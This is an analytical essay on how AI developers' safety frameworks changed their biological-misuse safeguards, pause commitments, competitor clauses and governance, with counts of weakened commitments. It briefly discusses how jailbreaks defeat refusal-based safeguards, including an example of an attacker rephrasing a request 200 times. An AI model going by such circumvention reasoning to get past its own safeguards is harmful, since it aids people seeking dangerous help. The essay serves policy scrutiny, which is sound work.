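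| Upper | ASL-4 standards expected, but not yet written | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses; advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats | A similar argument that covers well-resourced attackers; security roughly at SL4 |

SL4 is the fourth of five security levels in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. A system at this level could probably stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

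The new plan is firmer than the old one in one way at the novice threshold. Anthropic could previously have removed the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if it had concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Now it promises to keep protections at least as robust as the current ones, including classifiers at least as strong as the first ones it used for ASL-3.

Anthropic recommends less security for other developers than it plans for itself. The recommended precautions against "opportunistic" theft resemble the old ASL-2 standard, which Anthropic applied to models below the novice threshold and which was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. A developer would still have to argue that theft doesn't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and a serious argument might require stronger measures than Anthropic's examples.

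Anthropic now promises less at the upper threshold, but in firmer language. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) ranks commitments by their verbs, with "must" and "will" at the top, followed by "expect" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". In version 2.2, Anthropic made a second-rank commitment when it wrote that it expected the threshold to require ASL-4, whose security standard would protect against theft by states. Its commitment to that level of security now has the lowest rank, while its commitment to extend ASL-3 to more uses has the highest.

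This is a loss of protection, although some of what Anthropic gave up was only an intention. The company says it can't commit on its own to everything that would keep the world safe, a claim the next section examines. Anthropic recommends security at about SL4 for a model able to replace a world-leading weapons specialist, but for biology it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

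The gap also makes the May 2025 change more important. Greenblatt had pointed out that ASL-3 security must be good enough for every model between its own threshold and the next. In 2025 that range had an upper limit, because a model that crossed the upper biological threshold was supposed to get ASL-4 security. Under the current plan, a standard that Anthropic designed for models useful to amateurs could also be applied to a model useful to a well-funded weapons program. Members of such a program might be able to steal the model even if amateurs could not.

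Designating a model at the upper threshold might now change fairly little in practice. Anthropic expanded its biological safeguards with Fable 5 in June 2026, even though it judged the model below the threshold. If that expansion already covers the most likely routes to a novel weapon, the main new duty would be to advise policymakers. The dispute over whether Anthropic raised this threshold in May 2026 therefore matters less for its safeguards than it would have under version 2.2.

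### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

Under the beta version of its framework, OpenAI rated each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It could release the model only if the second rating was Medium or lower. This looked strict because it tied release to a definite result.

The trouble was that OpenAI planned to get the second rating by rerunning its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. As Stein-Perlman argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that has learned to refuse will usually do badly on such tests, because the testers don't try very hard to get around the refusals. A model that refused 99% of dangerous questions would look almost harmless in the second round. But an attacker who tried 200 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

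Version 2 dropped this method. A High model must now have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. OpenAI describes three ways to argue that they do:

- Malicious users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitoring catches these users before they do too much harm.
- OpenAI gives access only to people who won't misuse the model.

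Stein-Perlman considered these approaches valid and the old method "totally inadequate". The approaches don't all suit biology equally well. Monitoring works best when harm builds up slowly, as when a criminal uses a model for one fraud after another and loses access partway through. Revoking access does less to stop an attacker who already has the instructions for a pathogen and no longer needs the account.

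His main criticism was that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it has to be. Safeguards for High models should sufficiently minimize the risk, but he pointed out that this describes what any dangerous model needs equally well. Two executives could both say they had followed the framework even if one thought it sufficient to stop nine attackers in ten and the other insisted on 9,999 in 10,000.

For every safeguard it chooses, OpenAI promises to identify a way of measuring how well the safeguard works and a level it must reach. But OpenAI sets that level for each release and doesn't promise to publish it. One of its examples of evidence, how often people have jailbroken earlier models, also gives some cause for concern. Stein-Perlman thought this might be useful if the danger came from a hundred separate groups and it were safe for a few of them to succeed. It shows little about a single skilled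 team that works on a new model for months, and with a contagious pathogen one team may be enough.

Stein-Perlman had similar doubts about theft. The security appendix of OpenAI's framework consists largely of general principles, such as giving employees no more access than they need. He wanted OpenAI to specify which attackers it planned to stop, as Anthropic did. Being specific exposed Anthropic to criticism in May 2025 for excluding some insiders from its plans. OpenAI could exclude the same insiders without changing its framework.

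OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops a model that reaches High for biology, but it must have safeguards against misuse only before external release, which leaves a gap for use inside the company. Anthropic's first RSP, by contrast, required the company to record and monitor its own employees' use of an ASL-3 model.

Coggins and colleagues (2025) went further than Stein-Perlman. Their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, borrows a method from the study of technology and design. Affordance analysis asks what an object demands of people, what it encourages or discourages, and what it merely allows. A speed bump demands that drivers slow down, for example, while a sign only requests it. Applied to version 2's rules for a model that is High in biology, the same question gives roughly this result:

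| Strength | What version 2 provides for |
|---|---|
| Required | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm before external release; High-standard security; an internal Safeguards Report; some public information about the safeguards |
| Allowed | Choosing safeguards other than those in the appendix; rejecting the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the safeguards |
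| Encouraged at most | Tests of the safeguards by outsiders; opinions from independent experts |

The paper's title is accurate about particular practices. OpenAI calls its appendix a set of examples and warns readers not to treat it as a "definitive checklist", so a High rating doesn't guarantee any particular measure against misuse. But the first row does impose some obligations. OpenAI can't release a High model with no safeguards and claim to have followed its framework, and it must publish something about the safeguards it chose. It has guaranteed a result, but it decides for itself how strong that result must be.

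Version 2 is therefore neither clearly looser nor clearly tighter than the beta. The beta had a definite pass mark, but its test measured the wrong thing. Version 2 requires judging whether determined attackers would fail, which is what matters, but it sets no pass mark. A conscientious company would probably build better safeguards under version 2. A company looking for an excuse to release a model could easily satisfy either version, because the beta's test was weak and version 2's standard is undefined.

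### Meta's ban and smaller changes of wording

The most visible change is in Meta's framework. Version 1.1, from February 2025, had the heading "Do not release" for models that reached the High level, which version 2, published in April 2026, replaced with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta announced the change in its changelog, as Zhu recorded.

The difference is smaller than the headings make it look. Under the old heading, Meta also planned to add mitigations to reduce the risk to a moderate level, which suggests it might eventually have released the model. The new text allows release only if the safeguards reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower model. If tests without safeguards suggest that the model is High, Meta must also have "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu found that the passage had been strengthened in some ways and weakened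 in others, and counted it as weakened under a rule for mixed cases.

That seems right on balance, because Meta's default has changed from holding the model back to looking for a way to release it. The old wording also didn't require Meta to decide quickly whether its mitigations had worked. Still, if Meta applies the new test seriously, it would be very hard to pass for any model with public weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Anthropic noted the same problem in its own policy, warning that such a model might be unable to pass the experts' tests.

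Other developers loosened their safeguards by changing a few words. Zhu lists one such change in DeepMind's framework, which concerns the safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. The wording went from "will be updated through red-teaming", or simulated attacks, to "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind previously had to revise the safety case if testers found a new jailbreak after release, but it can now decide that no revision is needed.

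OpenAI made a similar change to its promises about outside testing and audits. The beta said OpenAI would continue to give external researchers and governments access for testing. Version 2 provides for outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. The beta also promised independent audits of OpenAI's test results. OpenAI ignored that promise, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and version 2 drops it. Stein-Perlman called the new text "weaker but more honest". Dropping a promise that a company isn't keeping takes away no protection, but it does stop critics from pointing out the breach.

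The important change at xAI was in who tests its safeguards. In its February 2025 draft, the company committed to having outsiders test them by attacking them. The version it published that August replaced this commitment, and Zhu found no explanation from the company. A developer that tests its own safeguards may be thorough, but it chooses the testers, how much time they get and which results to publish.

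Such edits are easy to overrate, because a company that "may" do something often does it anyway. They matter most when the company is under pressure and tempted to do only what it has to. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve frameworks and found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major actions, and tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them beforehand. The researchers thought waiting might be practical given how uncertain the technology is, but it means that outsiders can't assess the safeguards until the dangerous model exists.

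### Should a developer fix its safeguards in advance?

Developers have a good reason not to commit to detailed lists of safeguards. When Anthropic replaced its list in 2024, it said it wanted to adapt its safeguards as it came to understand them better. Suppose it had promised 50 hours of expert testing per subject, and automated attackers later became able to find more jailbreaks overnight than the experts could in a month. It would have to keep paying the experts to test, when they would be more useful designing better defenses. This kind of waste persuaded Stein-Perlman to stop preferring promises about particular measures.

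The argument supports letting companies choose their safeguards, but it doesn't explain why they can't commit to how well those safeguards must work. Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair each capability threshold with a measurable target for the safeguards. A company might promise that a team of experts with a fixed budget and three months would fail to get a complete answer to any question in a confidential set. It could meet this target with classifiers, restricted access or a method not yet invented. On the parts of their assessment that concern safeguards, the median company scored 21%, while a framework that combined the best existing provisions would have scored 54%. Much of the improvement they want is therefore already in some company's policy.

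Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones comes close to such a target, because it sets a minimum while allowing the company to replace the technology. However, outsiders can't compare the old classifiers with the new unless Anthropic runs the same attacks on both and publishes the results.

The argument about waste is weaker still for the list of attackers a company promises to stop. Specific measures go out of date as technology improves, but terrorists, criminals and dishonest employees will still be threats in five years, and a company can promise to stop them without committing to any particular tool. Anthropic's May 2025 change was to its list of attackers, so the case for flexible safeguards does little to justify it. Anthropic had to rely on its claim that theft by insiders adds little to the biological risk, and that claim gets harder to defend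 as its models become useful to people capable of stealing them.

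## When may a developer go ahead without the required safeguards?

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or delay a release until its safeguards were ready, except in an extreme emergency. In 2024, it allowed itself to use temporary substitutes for missing safeguards, and a footnote let it lower its requirements if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without safeguards. In February 2026, it withdrew the general promise. It kept a minimum level of protection for models with dangerous biological capabilities, but it no longer has an explicit duty to stop when a model reaches a biological threshold.

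### The pause commitment

Anthropic printed the commitment in bold near the start of its first RSP. It would pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy also set out what would happen when a test gave a warning. If the security measures for the next safety level were ready, staff would activate them and continue training. If they weren't, Anthropic would stop training and investigate how dangerous the model was, with three possible outcomes:

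- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and amend the policy before resuming.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

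Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep serving its partners with existing models during the pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two.

The emergency exception was narrow. Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help to prevent. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain the decision publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards doesn't fit that description, and Anthropic had separately refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.

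Anthropic also advertised the commitment. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

### Interim measures

Version 2.0 retained the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it made a pause less likely. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't apply them immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker or simpler temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's examples included blocking some answers, using a weaker model for a risky subject, and moving the weights to an isolated network. It would choose the measures that changed least for customers, as long as they were safe enough.

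If no interim measure worked, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security against theft. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. As in the first RSP, permission to train depended only on security against theft, so Anthropic could keep building more capable models before it knew how to release them safely.

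A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* thought the new rule for unmet safeguards "slightly worse" than the old one. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to stop offering a released model to new customers if it found the model more dangerous than it had thought. Under the 2024 policy (version 2.0), it could keep selling the model with interim measures. But it had to withdraw or delete the model if those measures failed, whereas in 2023 Anthropic expected withdrawal to be unnecessary in most cases and left the decision to delete to senior staff. The 2024 rule is stricter only if executives would be willing to admit that an interim measure had failed.

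Interim measures suit biological misuse better than many other risks, because the danger is concentrated in a few subjects. A company that can't yet prevent misuse of a new model's knowledge of virology can send virology questions to an older model and let the new one answer everything else. Anthropic later used this method as a regular safeguard for Fable 5. The method doesn't help against theft, because a thief gets the whole model.

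### What version 3.0 put in its place

Under the old policy, Anthropic tried to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that this was the wrong goal, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

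Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. In a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals that it says are not hard commitments. In a new Risk Report, due every three to six months, it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic could thus release a model even after concluding in a Risk Report that it is dangerous. It may decide to go ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks. If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with theirs, describe any benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

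Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Anthropic's biological assessments are vulnerable to this effect because they rely partly on each new model being only a little better than the last.

An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up AI research. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a similar argument about containing the risk, it must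 delay if necessary to match their safety.

Many plausible situations fall between these two. Suppose Anthropic is level with three other companies, two of them careful and one reckless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and one of its competitors isn't safe.

Neither duty depends on a biological threshold. A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, but not speed up AI research, wouldn't count as highly capable. If a model did count because of its research ability, Anthropic's argument for containing catastrophe would also have to cover biological weapons, but this protection is indirect. Only one commitment in the appendix could apply to a model dangerous in biology alone. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but says it won't necessarily delay anything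 to do so.

In April 2026, version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic classed this among changes that were mostly clarifications, which seems fair because a company can always consider pausing.

### What still binds Anthropic

Williams and Freund list the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They found that Anthropic had lowered none of its existing safeguards. Whatever competitors do, Anthropic still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, publish the new documents, let staff report violations anonymously, and commission a yearly outside check that it has followed its procedures.

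They also describe how the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even its remaining unilateral commitments, because it removed the language about pausing. If someone published a jailbreak that reliably got past the biology classifiers, and a proper repair took two months, Anthropic would have had to find an interim measure as good as ASL-3 or withdraw the model under version 2.0. Under version 3.4, it promises equally or more robust measures "over time", without specifying what it would do during those two months. It might well restrict biology questions, as it has before, but the policy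 no longer obliges it to withdraw the model if that fails.

### Did the threat of a pause distort safety work?

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old policy should have based its goals on what the company could achieve with effort rather than on what would make the risk low. At the novice threshold, the safeguards needed to make the risk low happened to be achievable. Teams across the company worked together on defenses against jailbreaks to meet the ASL-3 requirement, and he doubts that Anthropic would have built equally strong ones without it.

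Staff understood that the upper threshold would require protection against state-backed thieves, and company leaders thought models might well reach it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting deployment so heavily that the effect would be similar. The company could bet on measures that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope that models would take longer to reach the threshold than expected.

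Karnofsky also felt pressure on the assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed the upper threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so people had a strong incentive to conclude that it hadn't. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want its judgments to depend on resisting that pressure.

Later events allow a rough test of this argument for biology. Since February 2026, crossing the upper biological threshold would have had much milder consequences for Anthropic. If fear of a pause had been holding back a designation, one might have followed, but none has. Anthropic raised the threshold for most models in May, admitted in June that its judgment was much less clear than before, and has placed every later model below the threshold. Karnofsky could reply that the models do fall short, as the outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 found likely,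 and that the June admission is the kind of candor he wanted. Both may be true, but the February change hasn't yet produced a visibly different decision about biological risk.

The argument is weak at the novice threshold. While the old policy was fully in effect, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached that threshold because it suspected the model had. It could be this cautious because it had safeguards ready. The pressure arises when a threshold requires much more than the company can do.

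Anthropic closed that gap by removing the pause, but it could instead have kept the pause and promised less demanding safeguards. It considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could comply easily, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That is a reasonable objection to a token standard, but it doesn't rule out a firm promise of security somewhere between ASL-3 and protection against the best state hackers. Such a promise would have met Karnofsky's own test of being ambitious but achievable.

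### Would one company's pause make anyone safer?

Karnofsky believes that some of Anthropic's competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued similarly that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would raise the alarm, because a company may spend a long time unable to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of biology, where quick tests no longer settle whether a model is safe, longer studies have given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time those studies finish. If Anthropic paused on that evidence, others might dismiss it as alarmist. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible signal that spurred other companies and governments to act, and that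 admitting to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report won't get the same reaction. No leading company has tried a long pause, so there is little evidence either way.

For biological misuse, it matters a great deal who crosses the threshold first. Let *a* be the help that an attacker can get from Anthropic's model after safeguards, and *r* the help available from the most useful rival model. An attacker who can use either will choose the better one, so Anthropic's model adds

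max(0, *a* − *r*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected model gives 60 units of help and safeguards cut this to 10. If a rival has already released an unprotected model, *r* is 60, and removing Anthropic's safeguards adds nothing. If every rival model gives only 10, removing Anthropic's safeguards adds 50. The argument for going ahead therefore works for a company following others but not for one in the lead.

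The footnote in version 2.0 preserved this difference, because Anthropic could use it only if a rival had passed the threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds first, even if doing so adds considerably to the risk. He is right that the policy permits this at the upper biological threshold, provided Anthropic meets the ASL-3 minimum.

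Even companies that follow others can increase the total risk if each counts only the help its own model adds. If two companies each release an unprotected model that gives attackers 60 units of help, each can truthfully report that its model adds nothing to what the other provides. Yet attackers get 50 units more help than if both companies had used safeguards. The first RSP avoided this problem by not counting other companies' models.

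The case for going ahead also depends on what the safeguards cost. Anthropic found that it could apply ASL-3 unilaterally at a reasonable cost, so the fear of falling behind gives it no reason to drop those protections. Security against state-backed thieves is much more expensive. To show how hard it can be, Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes SL5, the highest of its five security levels, as "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends security at about SL4 for the upper biological threshold, and the remark about SL5 doesn't establish that this lower level is out of reach. SL4 may well be out of reach for a company moving at its present speed, and Karnofsky's doubts extend to protection against state-backed thieves more generally.

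A company can also sometimes guard against biological misuse without giving up its place in AI research. It can withhold answers about dangerous biology while it trains new models and studies their safety. Theft is harder to address, because a company that can't protect its weights can reduce the danger only by not having a model worth stealing.

An agreement among all the leading companies would remove the problem of acting alone. Karnofsky accepts that slowing down might be right if Anthropic could be assured that the others would do the same, but he doesn't think such an assurance is plausible.

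### The people who relied on the promise

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should accept the loss of trust from dropping its promise, even if dropping it was right, because people made decisions based on the promise and Anthropic benefited from those decisions. He does thank the company for admitting the change before the promise came due.

He has good evidence that Anthropic's employees encouraged a strong reading. When a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the bold sentence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that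 Anthropic was right to abandon it.

Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, prefers version 3.0 but concedes that the company's text and many of its staff gave a much more "ironclad" impression in 2023 and 2024. He calls this poor judgment and includes himself in the criticism.

Williams and Freund take a position between the two sides. They point out that the footnote had made Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, but say the company failed to correct people who thought a pause was binding. The change troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also argue that keeping the promise and using the escape clause would have tempted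 Anthropic to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small. That temptation remains under version 3.0, because the company can make the same claim in a Risk Report, although it must now show more of its reasoning.

People who relied on the promise lost much less at the novice threshold than at the upper one. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 and still applies them, although it had narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. People who supported the company because they expected it to guard models useful to amateurs mostly got what they expected.

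At the upper threshold, the footnote in version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements depending on what rivals did, so readers couldn't count on state-proof security in every case. But they could expect Anthropic not to be the first to cross the threshold without the required protection. Version 3.0 removed that assurance. The loss is narrower than headlines about abandoned safety promises suggest, but it concerns the more dangerous models.

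Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should now call its plans intentions, not commitments. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever makes a long and costly pause. His view may be too harsh for the ASL-3 minimum, because those protections are already running and cost relatively little. Anthropic therefore has less reason to abandon them than it had for abandoning a pause.

### How the competitor clauses compare

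When METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, it included an escape clause. It suggested that a developer might continue if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and government plainly that its work was no longer safe. All of Anthropic's versions before 3.0 had some exception for the conduct of others, and Google DeepMind warned in version 2.0 that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures. OpenAI's beta had no such clause, so OpenAI loosened its obligations in this respect by adding one in version 2.

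| Provision | When it applies | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Consult governments; explain publicly where possible |
| RSP 2.0 to 2.2 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to act |
| OpenAI version 2, section 4.3 | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously; don't meaningfully increase overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
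| RSP 3.0 to 3.4 | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic relies on how little its own models add | Publish extra analysis; get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if this argument plays a major role |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI can use it only after the triggering event has happened, while Anthropic could have acted on a forecast, and OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. That last condition is easy to meet if the rival publishes its model's weights, because users can then remove the rival's safeguards, and almost any protection OpenAI keeps would be stronger.

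OpenAI would still have to judge that lowering its own safeguards didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under the formula above, lowering them might add no risk, but only if attackers can use either model equally well. A beginner may find a popular chatbot much easier to use than one they have to install and run themselves. Since the novice threshold is about beginners, OpenAI shouldn't treat an unprotected model elsewhere as proof that its own safeguards no longer matter.

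DeepMind's version 3.0 let the company weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models as an ordinary part of deciding whether the risk was acceptable. OpenAI, by contrast, has to announce that it is making an exception, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

OpenAI has also committed to a pause under version 2 of its framework. If a model reaches Critical for biology, the company must halt its development until it has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026 as its models approach or reach the Critical levels, so this commitment may soon be tested, as Anthropic's was.

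### Who decides

All these provisions give company leaders a great deal of discretion. Under version 2.0 of the RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve safeguards themselves. However, the footnote about competitors was part of the rules on changing the policy, and changes required the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Version 3.0 gave the Trust more power in one case. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with rivals, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. But if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer justify the risk by the model's benefits, they can approve the report themselves and need only share it with the board and the Trust afterwards. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote would therefore have a reason to cite the model's benefits instead of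 competition.

As a remedy, Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. The upper biological threshold would be an obvious place to start. Few models would reach it, so the rule would rarely slow the company down.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision about safeguards, and a committee of the board can reverse it. A footnote in version 2 also allows the company to skip some decisions, because versions derived from a model below High will ordinarily need no added measures. This saves unnecessary work when OpenAI makes a smaller or faster copy of a harmless model. It is riskier when the original was only just below the threshold, because further training or better tools could push a later version over it.

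OpenAI promises to test updates that turn out to be unexpectedly more capable, but someone has to notice the increase first. OpenAI designated ChatGPT Agent High even though it scored much like o3, which suggests that the company shouldn't rely on test scores to detect such increases.

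## How often did revisions weaken commitments, and what does the law now require?

When AI developers changed an existing commitment in their safety frameworks, they weakened it about three times out of four. They also added many new commitments, and if each addition counts as a strengthening, they strengthened their frameworks about as often as they weakened them. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

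### How Zhu counted the changes

The three-in-four figure comes from Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, who compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Zhu identified 710 commitments, ranging in strength from "must" to "may", and recorded whether each was unchanged, stronger, weaker, missing, or new in the later version. Zhu classified a commitment as relocated if it remained only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.

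Zhu counted only material changes, such as replacing "will" with "may" or changing what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, what the company had to disclose, or what followed from a test result. Rewording a sentence without changing its strength didn't count. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu recorded it as weakened.

Zhu then checked whether the developer had told its readers about each change. Zhu counted a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its general subject without giving the direction or content of the change, and silent if it mentioned neither. Zhu couldn't score xAI's four revisions because xAI published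 no account of any of them.

Let *A*, *P* and *S* be the numbers of announced, partly announced and silent changes. Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the beta version of its framework and version 2. Its changelog fully announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 0.57 under the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and 0.24 under the lenient measure, which does not.

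OpenAI announced its competitor clause as the eleventh of twelve items in the changelog. The changelog didn't mention the footnote under which versions derived from a model below High ordinarily need no added safeguards, or that OpenAI had dropped its promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing.

### Which way the commitments moved

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
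|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| All twelve pairs | 230 | 76 | 173 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The rates in the last row cover only the eight revisions that came with an account. Across all twelve, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75%. Such changes were the majority of material changes in nine of the twelve revisions. Excluding changes that both weakened and strengthened a commitment lowers the overall share to 70%.

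In their early 2026 revisions, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 93% of the existing commitments it changed, and DeepMind did so for 38%. DeepMind explained its revision in six short items totaling 358 words, while Anthropic's account ran to more than 14,000 words. DeepMind still properly announced a larger share of its changes, 14 of 27 compared with Anthropic's 28 of 86. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up unilateral promises such as the pause commitment, but it described the changes in broad groups. For example, it didn't tell readers that it would no longer keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger protection than its basic standard.

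In those items, however, DeepMind properly announced the changes to eight of the ten commitments it strengthened and to none of the six it weakened.

Taken together, the eight revisions with an account show a similar but weaker pattern. On the strict measure, developers failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, or about 65% and 59% without DeepMind's two revisions. On the lenient measure, the figures for all eight are 33% and 30%, so developers were only slightly more likely to leave out a weakening entirely than a strengthening. More often, they said that something had changed without admitting that it had become weaker. Zhu doesn't infer an intention to mislead, since the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they have worked on.

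In May 2026, for example, Anthropic changed its upper biological threshold. Its version history lists which threshold changed but not whether it went up or down. Under Zhu's rules, that entry alone would make the change partly announced. But Anthropic also published a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked, and Zhu treats redlined changes as announced. Readers still have to interpret the edits themselves, and Mowshowitz and Anthropic disagreed about which way the threshold moved.

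As a check outside the main count, Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1. It contained five material changes, four weakenings and one addition. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's prose summaries properly described only three. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer edited a framework without giving it a new version number. In March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework from models that matched or exceeded the most capable existing ones to only those that exceeded them. In August 2025 xAI deleted "AISI" (AI Security Institute) from a list of organizations it had worked with to choose topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu considered Meta's change material but not xAI's.

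### What the 75% leaves out

The figure is a share of changes to existing commitments, so it excludes the 173 new ones. Counting each new commitment as a strengthening brings the total to about 480 material changes, of which 48% weakened something. That percentage probably understates how much developers weakened their commitments, because some of the new ones are small and a third of the 173 come from Meta's 2026 revision alone. But leaving out new commitments entirely overstates the weakening.

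The figure also isn't a share of all commitments. About 540 of the 710 commitments came from the earlier versions, and the rest were additions. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these earlier commitments, or 43%, and left about the same number unchanged.

Every change counts equally. Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion every six months about how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. That counts as one weakening, and so does Meta's replacement of "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".

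The count is only indirect evidence about biological weapons, because Zhu sorted commitments by function, such as setting a threshold or disclosing results, rather than by type of danger. The published tables therefore contain no separate rate for biology, but a researcher could pick out the biological commitments by hand from the passages quoted in the coding sheet.

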